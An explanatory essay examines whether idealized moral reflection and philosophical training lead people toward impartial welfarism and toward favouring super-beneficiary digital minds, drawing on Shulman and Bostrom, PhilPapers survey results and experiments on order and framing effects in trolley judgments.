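# Whether moral reflection and philosophical expertise push people toward impartial welfarism

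## The prediction and the claims it depends on

Welfarism holds that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off the beings in it are. Impartial welfarism adds that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whichever beings have them and whatever those beings are made of. Classical utilitarianism is the best-known form, and philosophers have long applied it to poverty, punishment and the treatment of animals. More recently, they have applied it to digital minds, meaning computer systems that have subjective experience. Nobody has shown that any exist. But if they came to exist and could live very well on few resources, an impartial welfarist would have a reason to give them resources that could have gone to humans.

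Some writers predict that people who reflected long and well enough would come to value everyone's welfare impartially, and would then favour digital minds with a great capacity for welfare over themselves. This prediction is about what such people would conclude, so it could be true even if impartial welfarism is mistaken.

The two halves of the prediction usually appear separately. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, comes close to the first in *Future-proof ethics*. He looks for ethical decisions that will still look good after a great deal of moral progress, including progress in a person's own thinking. His leading candidate is an ethic that weighs all benefits and harms on one scale and counts every being that can feel pleasure and suffering, including digital persons. He has reservations about it, and he does not say that humans should cede the world to anyone.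 Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) addresses the second half. It explains how digital minds could come to have far stronger claims on resources than humans have, but it does not predict that reflective people would yield to those claims.

### A thousand to one

Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources to divide between equal numbers of humans and digital minds, all of whom already exist. Each unit of resources gives a human 1 unit of welfare or a digital mind 1,000, regardless of how many units they already have. If humans receive a share *s* of the resources, total welfare is 10,000 × (1,000 − 999*s*). This total falls as *s* rises, so anyone who wants to maximize it would give humans none of the resources.

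| Rule | Units to humans | Units to digital minds | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Guaranteed human share of 0.01% | 1 | 9,999 | 9,999,001 |
| Guaranteed human share of 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,001,000 |
| Equal split of resources | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,005,000 |
| Equal welfare for both groups | about 9,990 | about 10 | about 19,980 |

An equal split gives up almost half of the attainable welfare, and a 10% guarantee gives up about a tenth. People who defend either have to appeal to something besides total welfare, perhaps an equal claim on shared resources or property that humans already hold. In the last row, someone who wants both groups to be equally well off gives nearly everything to humans, because humans need far more resources to reach the same level.

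This result depends heavily on the assumption of constant returns. If a human's first few units of resources did more good than a digital mind's ten-thousandth, producing the greatest total would require giving humans those units first. But software is easy to copy, so when more resources would do little for one digital mind, the next unit can run another.

### Welfarism, impartiality and aggregation

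A person can be impartial without being a welfarist. Someone who thinks every sentient being has the same right not to be killed will refuse to kill one human to save two digital minds, or one digital mind to save two humans. She is impartial because species and substrate make no difference to her, but she is not a welfarist because she considers what people do to one another and not only how well off everyone ends up. A welfarist can also be partial, like a man who cares only about welfare but gives his daughter's ten times as much weight as anyone else's.

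Aggregation is the step from many individuals' welfare to one ranking of outcomes. The simplest method is to add the welfare up, and the dramatic form of the prediction depends on this method. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for the worse off, so they add up a curved function of each being's welfare, such as its square root or logarithm, instead of the welfare itself. In the thousand-to-one case, the best division with square roots gives humans about 10 of the 10,000 units. With logarithms it gives them 5,000, because log(1,000*y*) is log 1,000 plus log *y*, so the digital minds' advantage becomes a constant that no division can alter. Two welfarists who are equally free of prejudice can therefore differ by a factor of 500 over what humans should get. Both treat beings at the same level of welfare alike, but both count an extra unit of welfare for less when it goes to a being who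 is already better off, which puts them outside impartial welfarism in the strict sense.

Prioritarianism protects humans less when the number of beings can change. A unit of resources spent on a new digital mind yields 1,000 units of welfare, which count for about 32 if each being's welfare is valued at its square root. The same unit spent on a human who has nothing else counts for 1. A prioritarian who counts the creation of a happy being as a gain will therefore keep creating digital minds.

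The remaining term, idealized reflection, means the reflection people would do with full information, clear reasoning and ample time. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* quotes a well-known version from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which refers to what humans would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The third condition contains a value judgement, because someone who wishes to be more loyal to her family and someone who wishes to be fairer to strangers would idealize themselves in different directions. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists further choices of this kind in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), such as how much weight a thinker gives first intuitions relative to simplicity, and how far she is willing to let reflection move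 her from her starting preferences.

### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 posed a problem for utilitarians by imagining a "utility monster" that gained more from every sacrifice than others lost. Shulman and Bostrom also distinguish the super-patient, a being whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than humans. The thousand-to-one case can arise even if digital minds have the same moral status as humans.

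They describe nine routes by which super-beneficiaries could arise. Several would let the same resources support more life. Digital minds could reproduce as fast as someone can supply hardware, and they would need no housing, food or medicine. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Fast hardware could also let a digital mind live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

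Other routes depend on what welfare consists in. If it is pleasure, designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that limit human enjoyment, and might also make more intense pleasure possible. Shulman and Bostrom argue that selection pressure for intense pain was stronger than for intense pleasure, because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a few moments in a fire but can't gain anything comparable from a meal. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, a digital mind could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. Unusually strong preferences are harder to make sense of, since standard utility theory measures the strength of a preference only against the same agent's other preferences. On theories that list several objective goods, digital minds could surpass humans in knowledge, friendship or achievement.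 The last route is to change the size of minds. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, many tiny minds yield the most welfare; if it grows faster, a few giant ones do. The best size would match the human one only by coincidence.

These routes rest on different theories of welfare, so the case survives if one theory fails. But it does not establish any particular ratio, and the figure of 1,000 is a stipulation. The commentary *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* also points out a flaw in the list: rapid reproduction makes digital minds numerous without making any one of them better at turning resources into welfare. This difference matters to anyone who denies that many small claims can together outweigh one large one, though not to someone who simply adds up welfare.

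Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans who shared the world with super-beneficiaries ought to transfer everything to them, and ought to perish once humans were no longer useful. Less extreme principles also lead to conflict, for example over a basic income paid to every resident. If all receive the same sum while digital minds multiply, the sum eventually falls below what a human needs to live. If officials instead set payments so that each buys the same benefit, most of the money still goes to the digital minds, who can live most cheaply.

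They propose a compromise between giving all resources to humans and giving all to super-beneficiaries: super-beneficiaries would get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. By the standard of total welfare, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that by ordinary human standards it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world enormously richer. The compromise depends on that growth, since 0.01% of a stock of resources the size of today's economy would leave humanity to starve, while 0.01% of one a million times larger would be a hundred times everything humans now have. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay hostile to utilitarians at AI companies, likens the human share to a terrarium.

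The compromise also has to last. Before anyone creates super-beneficiaries, both sides gain by agreeing to it. Afterwards, a strict maximizer could still raise total welfare by taking the last 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom see making the compromise last as the harder problem, and propose creating digital minds that themselves want to uphold it. The choices reflective people would make therefore matter most where no compromise that asks little of either side is available, or where one starts to break down.

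### The five claims

For the prediction to hold, five things have to be true.

1. Reflection leads people to prefer greater total welfare to rules against harm.
2. Reflection weakens their partiality to themselves, their kin and their species.
3. The wider concern reaches digital minds.
4. It holds when humans lose by it and the beneficiaries do not yet exist.
5. The change continues in the same direction under idealization.

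The five claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. But the claims may well be true or false together. A person drawn to one simple principle could adopt the first four in a single step, in which case the later claims would add little doubt once the first was established.

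The first two claims are that reflection causes a change, but much of the available evidence shows only a difference between groups. Suppose a survey finds that philosophers care more about total welfare than other people do. Their training may have persuaded them, or people who already thought that way may have been more likely to take up philosophy (a selection effect). Temperament may also incline some people both to philosophy and to utilitarian answers. The survey alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. An experiment can if researchers randomly assign people to reflect or to do something else, because the two groups then differ beforehand only by chance. Even so, participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly (a demand effect). Such experiments also tend to be short, whereas the prediction concerns reflection that lasts longer than any laboratory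 study could.

The same difficulty arises with whole societies. Many people attribute the spread of liberal and egalitarian values to reason. Forethought suggests it could instead have come from a single wave of change that could have gone differently, from economic conditions that happened to reward such values, or from pressure to conform for the sake of peace and trade. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Altruistic values could even become dominant without anyone changing their mind, if patient altruists saved more and had more children than everyone else.

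Researchers mostly use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others, to test whether reflection favours total welfare over rules. Evidence for the claim would be that people induced to think harder accept the harm more often, and do so to save the greater number. Higher acceptance alone would not be enough, since some people accept the harm because they care little about the victim. Evidence against the claim would be that reflective people keep the rule against harming the one person, or come to adopt it. Karnofsky is a difficult case for both sides because he accepts that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm, yet keeps personal rules about honesty and promises, and applies the utilitarian part of his view only where it does not conflict with them. Someone with his views might give up his own share to digital minds but refuse to take other people's shares.

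The best test of partiality is what people will give up. The philosopher Peter Singer's argument that reason widens concern implies that reflection should raise impartial beneficence, which is people's willingness to make sacrifices to help strangers as much as they would help themselves or those close to them. Larger gifts to strangers after reflection would support his argument. If people instead concluded on reflection that parents ought to favour their children, that would be evidence against it. People may also fail to act on their conclusions. Forethought imagines a person buying a birthday present who suspects that years of ethical thought would leave her unable to justify favouring her partner over anyone else, and asks whether she would really follow that later self's advice.

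With digital minds, a dispute about facts can easily be mistaken for a dispute about values. Someone who gives a digital mind no weight may doubt that it feels anything, or may accept that it feels and discount it anyway. Only the second position rejects what Shulman and Bostrom call substrate non-discrimination, the principle that two beings with the same functioning and the same experience have the same moral status whatever they are made of. The useful studies are therefore those that stipulate that the digital mind has experiences, or separately measure whether participants believe it does. If people whose concern for animals had grown through argument extended that concern to machines, that would support the prediction. Moret expects resistance because people favour those who are close and similar to them, and he cites factory farming as a sign of how little weight humans give to other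 species. But factory farming shows how people behave now, mostly without much reflection, so it is only indirect evidence of what they would think after a great deal of it.

The fourth claim combines two difficulties, which a good test would vary separately. Humans lose, and the winners do not exist yet, so not creating them deprives nobody. Many people are drawn to the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Read strictly, it implies no duty to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the strict reading also removes any reason to protect future generations from climate change, and they expect most people to settle for giving existing people some extra weight. Evidence that reflective people would share fairly with existing digital minds but refuse to create more at human expense would count against the claim.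 Writers on the subject seem to hesitate at about this point. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, and finds that all three endorse principles that could radically demote human interests but then recommend fairly conservative policies. The three writers may be prudent, or they may be unwilling to go further however much they reflect.

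No one can observe idealized people, so evidence on the fifth claim has to come from trends. The prediction would gain support if longer and better-informed reflection moved people further than brief reflection did, and if people who started far apart moved toward each other. It would lose support if the movement stopped or reversed, or if people's views spread further apart. Forethought expects them to spread further apart. Two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles, and people may likewise agree now because none of them has reflected very far. Even two convinced utilitarians, the essay argues, could disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. That disagreement matters less for the prediction than for Forethought's own question, which is whether people would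 agree closely enough to reach a nearly ideal future, because two utilitarians who disagreed about what kind of digital mind to build might still agree that it should get the resources before they did.

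## What professional philosophers believe, and whether training explains it

Professional philosophers think about arguments for a living, and ethicists think about moral ones. If reflection leads people to impartial welfarism, the view should be more common among philosophers than in other groups, and most common among ethicists. The fullest record of their views is the PhilPapers Survey, first run in 2009 and repeated with many more questions in autumn 2020.

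The organizers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the 2020 survey. About four in five held regular posts in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, and the rest worked elsewhere but published in English. The survey was completed by 1,785 people, a response rate of 23%. Everyone received 40 main questions and ten chosen at random from another 60, and could choose to answer the remaining 50.

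Philosophers who did not take the survey may hold different views from those who did. Metaphysicians and epistemologists were more likely to take part than other specialists, and men were more likely to than women. The organizers reweighted the answers to correct for these differences. The share favoring consequentialism fell from 29.8% to 28.7% (counting people who skipped the question), and most other figures moved by less than three percentage points. But the organizers could not correct for unknown traits of the non-respondents, such as how strongly they felt about ethics.

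Respondents could accept an answer or lean toward it, and they could endorse more than one answer to a question. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* therefore gives two percentages for each answer. The inclusive figure counts everyone who endorsed the answer, and the exclusive figure counts only those who endorsed no other.

| Question | Answer | Inclusive | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical theory | Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
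| | Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| | Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Footbridge case | Push the man | 22.0% | 21.6% |
| | Don't push | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| Eating animals | Omnivorism | 48.0% | 47.1% |
| | Vegetarianism | 26.5% | 23.9% |
| | Veganism | 18.4% | 16.5% |
| Well-being | Objective list | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| | Desire satisfaction | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| | Hedonism | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Experience machine | Would not enter | 76.9% | 76.9% |
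| Mind uploading | Death | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| | Survival | 27.5% | 27.2% |

The two figures differ most on ethical theory, where about 15% of respondents endorsed more than one option. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome, and virtue ethicists start from the character of a good person. Deontology is slightly ahead of consequentialism on the inclusive count and slightly behind on the exclusive count, and no theory has a majority on either.

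### How the answers bear on the prediction

None of these theories is the same as welfarism. A consequentialist is not a welfarist if she thinks that equality or the survival of a species can make an outcome better even when nobody is better off. A deontologist may rank outcomes purely by welfare and still refuse to kill someone to bring about the best one. Only people who are both welfarists and consequentialists would always do whatever produces the most welfare, so at most about 31% of respondents would, and probably far fewer. We can't infer from this what the others would do with their own resources, since a deontologist could give her whole share to digital minds without breaking any rule.

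The footbridge case tests the first of the five claims, that reflection leads people to prefer greater total welfare to rules against harm. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pushing a man off a bridge into its path would save them. 22.0% of respondents thought that one ought to push him. In a companion case, turning the trolley onto a side track would kill one person instead of five, and 63.4% thought that one ought to turn it. The number of people saved matters to most philosophers, but most also reject using a man's body to save more people.

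The 22.0% figure for the footbridge question is a low estimate of how many would accept the sacrifice, because someone who thinks pushing is permissible but optional might not choose "push". Some consequentialists may also refuse because they expect a habit of sacrificing people this way to have bad long-run effects. The correlation between consequentialism and choosing "push" was 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a philosopher's theory only moderately predicts her answer.

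Nearly half of respondents thought it permissible to eat both meat and other animal products, while 44.9% accepted or leaned toward vegetarianism or veganism. The question does not measure speciesism directly. A philosopher may oppose factory farming while thinking a pig's pain matters much less than a human's. Another may count the pig's pain equally and still approve of eating animals that had good lives and would not otherwise have existed. Another question asked whether environmental ethics should be anthropocentric, meaning centred on human interests, and 50.7% said no while 42.2% said yes. Some who said no presumably value species and ecosystems for their own sake, which a welfarist does not.

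On well-being, 12.7% of respondents are hedonists, who think that only pleasure and the absence of suffering make a life go well, and 53.2% are objective-list theorists, who add goods such as knowledge and friendship. Favoring an objective list doesn't mean rejecting welfarism, which leaves open what welfare consists in. But the disagreement does affect which digital minds would count as super-beneficiaries. Hedonists would rate the welfare of a system that did nothing but feel intense pleasure much higher than objective-list theorists would.

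Most respondents also said that they would not enter the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experiences she likes while she floats in a tank. This suggests that they want more from life than pleasant experiences. But they were asked whether they would enter, not whether entering would be good for them, and someone could refuse because her children need her.

Among respondents, 39.2% accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, 26.8% rejected it or leaned against it, and the remaining third did neither. Only 3.4% thought that some AI systems of 2020 were conscious. These answers concern facts, not values, and idealized people might find AI consciousness more or less plausible than today's philosophers do. The survey had no question about how much weight a conscious machine should get.

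The question about uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces a person's brain, is about personal identity. The 54.2% who regard it as death may think the emulation would be conscious and happy but someone else. This matters for the fourth claim, that concern for digital minds persists even when humans lose by it. People who think they could survive as uploads might see a digital future as one they could join, while the majority would see the digital minds that got the resources as other beings.

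### Ethicists and other philosophers

If training in ethics pushed people toward impartial welfarism, ethicists should favor it more than other philosophers do. The organizers compared specialists with everyone else on each question. They left out answers outside the listed options, so the percentages below are higher than those for the whole sample.

| Specialism | Answer | Specialists | Other philosophers |
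|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| Normative ethics | Turn the trolley | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| Normative ethics | Push the man | 24.2% | 29.4% |
| Normative ethics | Morality rests on general principles | 75.9% | 58.6% |
| Applied ethics | Omnivorism | 40.6% | 55.1% |
| Value theory | Enter the experience machine | 12.9% | 16.4% |
| Value theory | Desire-satisfaction theory of well-being | 19.8% | 27.2% |

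Specialists in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong, were more likely than other philosophers to be deontologists. The organizers did not list consequentialism among the statistically significant differences. The specialists were more willing to turn the trolley but less willing to push the man, as one would expect of people who distinguish killing as a side effect from killing as a means. They were also more likely to think that morality rests on general principles. That fits the idea that ethicists look for simple rules, but the rules they settle on are not especially consequentialist.

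The difference on animals does go in the predicted direction. Applied ethicists were 14.5 points less likely than other philosophers to accept omnivorism. The difference was small among specialists in normative ethics, 48.7% of whom accepted or leaned toward vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 44.9% of all respondents. These figures don't measure whether ethicists eat less meat. With 100 questions and a 5% threshold for significance, chance alone would produce around five significant differences, so the modest gaps on the two trolley questions are more likely to be due to chance than the large gap on omnivorism.

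Even a real gap between ethicists and other philosophers could come entirely from selection. Suppose 300 of 1,000 philosophy graduate students are consequentialists, and 20% of them go into ethics because the subject excites them, but only 10% of the other students do. Ethics gains 60 consequentialists and 70 others, so 46% of ethicists are consequentialists, compared with 240 of the 870 people elsewhere in philosophy, or 28%. Selection alone has produced a gap of nearly 19 points, without anyone changing their mind.

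Selection can also hide an effect of training. If 20% of new ethicists were consequentialists, against 30% of other philosophers, and training converted one in eight of the remaining ethicists, both groups would end up at 30%. The similar rates of consequentialism in the survey could therefore mean that training has no effect or that it offsets a difference in who goes into ethics.

In philosophy of religion, 77.8% of specialists were theists, compared with 17.0% of other philosophers. This is probably a selection effect, with religious people more likely to choose the field. That explanation is simpler than conversion, though studying the arguments may have converted some specialists. The organizers note that they cannot tell from their data whether specializing in a field changes philosophers' views or whether philosophers choose fields that suit the views they already hold.

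Younger philosophers were more likely to accept veganism (a correlation of 0.27 with year of birth) and less likely to accept omnivorism (−0.24). If years of philosophical reflection were the main cause of concern for animals, we would expect the opposite, because older philosophers have had longer to reflect. A change between generations seems more likely. Argument could still explain part of that change, because younger philosophers had a large literature on animals to read as students, and their older colleagues did not.

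Temperament may also influence philosophers' views. Byrd, a philosopher who studies reasoning, reports that philosophers are prone to systematic reasoning errors and that these errors are related to their views. Philosophers who reason more carefully may therefore hold different views for reasons that have little to do with their training. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to follow people from before they took up philosophy, ideally alongside similar people who never took it up.

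### The same philosophers eleven years later

Some philosophers answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020, which provides rare evidence of how individual views change over a decade of professional work. Selection into philosophy cannot explain changes within this group. The group almost certainly had 337 members, because every published percentage for it corresponds to a whole number of people out of 337. The headcounts below assume that total.

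| Sole answer on ethical theory | 2009 | 2020 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 29.4% (99 people) | 23.7% (80) | −4.0 |
| Deontology | 22.8% (77) | 20.8% (70) | −0.4 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% (54) | 18.7% (63) | +4.4 |
| Other, several or no answer | 31.8% (107) | 36.8% (124) | |

The last column shows what PhilPeople calls swing, which is the change in an answer's relative strength from 2009 to 2020. Relative strength is the answer's percentage minus the average percentage for all the listed answers to the question. Consequentialism was 6.7 points above the three theories' average of 22.7% in 2009 and 2.6 points above their average of 21.1% in 2020, so its swing was about −4.0.

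The organizers use swing because the 2020 questionnaire made it easier to endorse several answers, which lowered the exclusive figures for every option. Swing cancels out a fall that affects all options equally, but it can also exaggerate a change. The swing toward virtue ethics is 4.4 points, though only nine more people gave it as their sole answer. And if consequentialists were especially likely to endorse two theories once that became easier, the result would be a swing away from consequentialism.

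The published figures give only the net change, but whether these shifts exceed noise depends on how many people changed their answers in each direction. Suppose 33 of the 99 consequentialists abandoned the view and 14 other people adopted it. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. If 50 had abandoned it and 31 had adopted it, the figure would be about 5%. But the two surveys shared 30 questions, and this is one of the larger swings among them. A result with a 1% probability has roughly a one-in-four chance of appearing at least once in 30 independent comparisons. Chance could more easily explain the change in virtue ethics. If 20 people had adopted it and 11 had abandoned it, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time.

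The panel's largest shift was on the trolley case, where the share refusing to turn the trolley rose by 5.9 points. The number who refused rose from 21 to 36, which would be hard to explain by chance alone. But a footbridge question added in the 2020 survey could account for the whole shift, because philosophers who saw it first were less willing to turn the trolley. Among all respondents who chose one of the two listed answers, 89.2% would turn it if they saw the trolley case first and 77.5% if they saw the footbridge case first. If half the panel saw the footbridge case first, this effect would lower the panel's share in favour of turning by about six points. That share, counted the same way, fell from 92% to 86%.

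Among philosophers in comparable departments, whether or not they had answered before, the swing away from consequentialism was only about half a point. The panel is therefore weak evidence that working philosophers drift away from consequentialism, and it shows no sign that they drift toward it. Most swings in the panel were under two points, which the organizers take to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. But many individual changes could also have cancelled each other out. Either way, if continued reflection steadily favoured consequentialism, one would expect philosophers to have moved toward it over those eleven years, and they did not.

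### Order and framing

The organizers were not surprised that the footbridge question affected answers to the trolley case. They had tested for this effect because of earlier experiments by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. Whether it is right to kill one person to save five doesn't depend on the order in which someone considers two cases. If careful thinkers apply stable principles to cases, order should affect them less than it affects other people.

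In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Order affected all the groups' judgments to a similar degree. Schwitzgebel describes the usual pattern in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (2012). People who first consider pushing someone in front of a trolley judge it wrong, and then judge turning the trolley about equally wrong. People who first consider turning the trolley tend to approve of it, but not of pushing.

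After the cases, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. Of the philosophers who had seen the trolley case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the pushing case first. When the order of two pairs of cases favored the doctrine, 70% endorsed it, compared with 28% when the order of both pairs disfavored it. The gap was similar, at 62% and 29%, even among people with doctorates in philosophy who specialized or claimed competence in ethics. Schwitzgebel concludes that in such cases philosophers use their skill less to apply principles consistently than to find principles that justify judgements they have already made.

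One commenter on his post, Jeremy Pierce, objected that philosophers are supposed to revise principles in the light of cases, so those in the experiment may have been using a legitimate method. Schwitzgebel replied that if the order of two questions determines what someone thinks about the cases, then the principles she fits to them also depend on that order, which she would not accept as a reason for holding a principle. This would matter for the prediction, because two equally reflective people could end up with different views on using someone as a means after meeting the same arguments in a different order.

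Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tried to find conditions under which the effect would shrink. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group, chosen at random, read instructions to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and then had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Everyone rated two actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad): turning the trolley, and either pushing a man off the bridge or using a lever to drop him through a trapdoor.

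Participants gave turning the trolley an average rating of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Only 24% rated pushing and turning alike if they saw turning first, compared with 45% if they saw pushing first. The effect was about as large for philosophers as for the other academics. It was no smaller when participants were made to reflect, or among those who were familiar with the cases, claimed expertise or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike in one order and 56% in the other, a bigger shift than the 42% to 52% among other philosophers. The difference between the shifts was not quite statistically significant, so it is poor evidence that ethicists are more susceptible than other philosophers, but the order certainly affected them too.

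The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people. Program A saves 200 for certain, and Program B has a one-quarter chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of survivors is 200 under both. When the text described the outcomes in terms of deaths, 79% of philosophers and 83% of other academics chose the gamble. When it described them in terms of lives saved, 32% and 43% did. Rewording the outcomes reversed the majority in both groups without changing the number of lives at stake, which is what a welfarist would look at.

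The psychologist David Mandel has defended such answers by suggesting that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it reasonable to prefer the sure option. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people who read the wording this way should respond to it the same way each time, but participants who had already seen a similar problem with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split. The researchers allow that there may be another rational explanation.

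The finding about principles replicated less well. In 2015, 59% of philosophers who saw turning first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, against 62% of those who saw pushing or dropping first, so the large shift found in 2012 did not reappear. However, only 66 philosophers were in a condition close to the original, too few for a fair comparison. Support for a different principle did shift a little: 32% of philosophers who had seen the trapdoor thought that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had seen the push. Overall, there is strong evidence that order affects philosophers' judgements about trolley cases and mixed evidence that it affects the principles they endorse.

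The PhilPapers data also suggest that the effect of question order is limited. Among respondents who would not push the man, 67.1% would turn the trolley if they had seen the footbridge case first and 83.6% if they had seen it second. Among those who would push, nearly everyone would turn the trolley whichever case they saw first. The organizers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no reliable effect of order. One pair was the footbridge case and ethical theory, and two others combined the question of which beings are conscious with a question about consciousness or machine understanding. Philosophers' broad commitments therefore seem steadier than their verdicts on a few famous cases. This steadiness is ambiguous evidence for the prediction, since a commitment can be steady because it is well reasoned or because its holder no longer questions it.

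### The defence of expertise

Experiments show that ordinary people's moral judgements shift with irrelevant details. Philosophers have responded with the expertise defence, which holds that the judgements that count in philosophy are those of trained philosophers, whose experience protects them from such influences. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less sensitive to factors that have no bearing on the truth.

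Their own experiment tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it. Philosophers showed a difference about as large as other people's, but in the opposite direction. So the philosophers' intuitions were different but no more reliable. If training can change the direction of a bias without weakening it, then a distinctive view among philosophers is not by itself a sign of better reasoning.

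Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that even experts' judgements about free will varied with their personality. This influence is harder to dismiss than that of question order, because personality lasts. A philosopher can reconsider two cases in a different order, but she can't easily find out what she would have concluded with a different temperament. If moral views depend on personality in a similar way, people with different temperaments could continue to disagree however much they reflect.

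The philosophers Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann suggest in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* that the expertise defence may have protected its supporters only temporarily, since researchers can easily run the same tests on philosophers. They note that later studies have confirmed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings. Their own experiment on five well-known biases gave the defence a little support, because expert ethicists did slightly better than laypeople on some of them, though they were not immune.

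None of this shows that philosophers reason badly in general. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did better than others on short mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating arguments and evidence. Someone who gets one of those mathematical problems wrong can find out, but an ethicist who misjudges the footbridge case never receives such a correction, so she may become better at defending her judgement without making a better one. Idealized people would presumably be free of order and framing effects, but that would not tell us which theory they would adopt.

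The 2015 experiment offers a hint about which way reflection pushes people, because the instruction to reflect changed their judgements even though it left the order effects intact. Participants told to reflect took about twice as long over the trolley cases, typically 98 seconds on the first one compared with 49 in the control group. They judged pushing and dropping the man to be worse than the control group did, but their view of turning the trolley barely changed. Only 39% of them rated the two cases alike, compared with 54% of the control group. The extra thought made both philosophers and other academics more inclined to distinguish between ways of killing one person to save five, which would be equivalent if only total welfare mattered.

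## Does reflection favour sacrificing one person to save more?

The people whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect became more opposed to pushing the man off the bridge. The best-known psychological theory of judgements about sacrificial dilemmas, the dual-process theory proposed by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues in 2001, predicts the opposite. According to the theory, a quick emotional reaction that makes harming the victim seem wrong competes with slower reasoning that compares how many people would die under each option. If the theory is right, people who reason more should be more willing to sacrifice one person for several. That would support the first of the five claims, that reflection leads people to prefer greater total welfare to rules against harm.

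Psychologists call it the utilitarian answer to accept harming one person to save more, and the deontological answer to refuse. These labels describe people's answers, not their reasons, so a person can give the utilitarian answer out of callousness. Spears, Okan and colleagues cite a study linking higher blood alcohol to more utilitarian answers, a result that is hard to attribute to better reasoning (*Can induced reflection affect moral decision-making?*).

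Greene's team based the theory on brain scans. Areas associated with deliberate control were more active when people accepted the harm, and areas associated with emotion were more active when they refused it. In 2008, Greene and others gave 82 people a second mental task while they judged dilemmas. The task slowed their utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones, which suggests that only the utilitarian answers needed the mental resources it was using. But *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) lists two later studies, one with 311 people, that did not find this slowing.

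The emotional half of the theory has better support. In three studies that Bostyn and colleagues cite, people with more empathic concern gave more deontological answers, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.30. Other research suggests that these people are averse to the act of killing, and that concern for the victim does not explain their answers.

The evidence on reasoning is much more mixed. Researchers have hurried people, distracted them, kept them awake and printed dilemmas in hard-to-read fonts. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) cites 12 papers in which such methods changed people's answers as the theory predicts and 10 in which they did not. Greene's 2008 paper is among the 10, because distracting people with a second task changed only the speed of their answers. This count ignores the size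 and quality of the studies, and researchers may have left failures unpublished.

### Making people reflect

Many of these studies use the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people's first thought is 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. The arithmetic is easy, so the test is supposed to measure whether people check their first answer.

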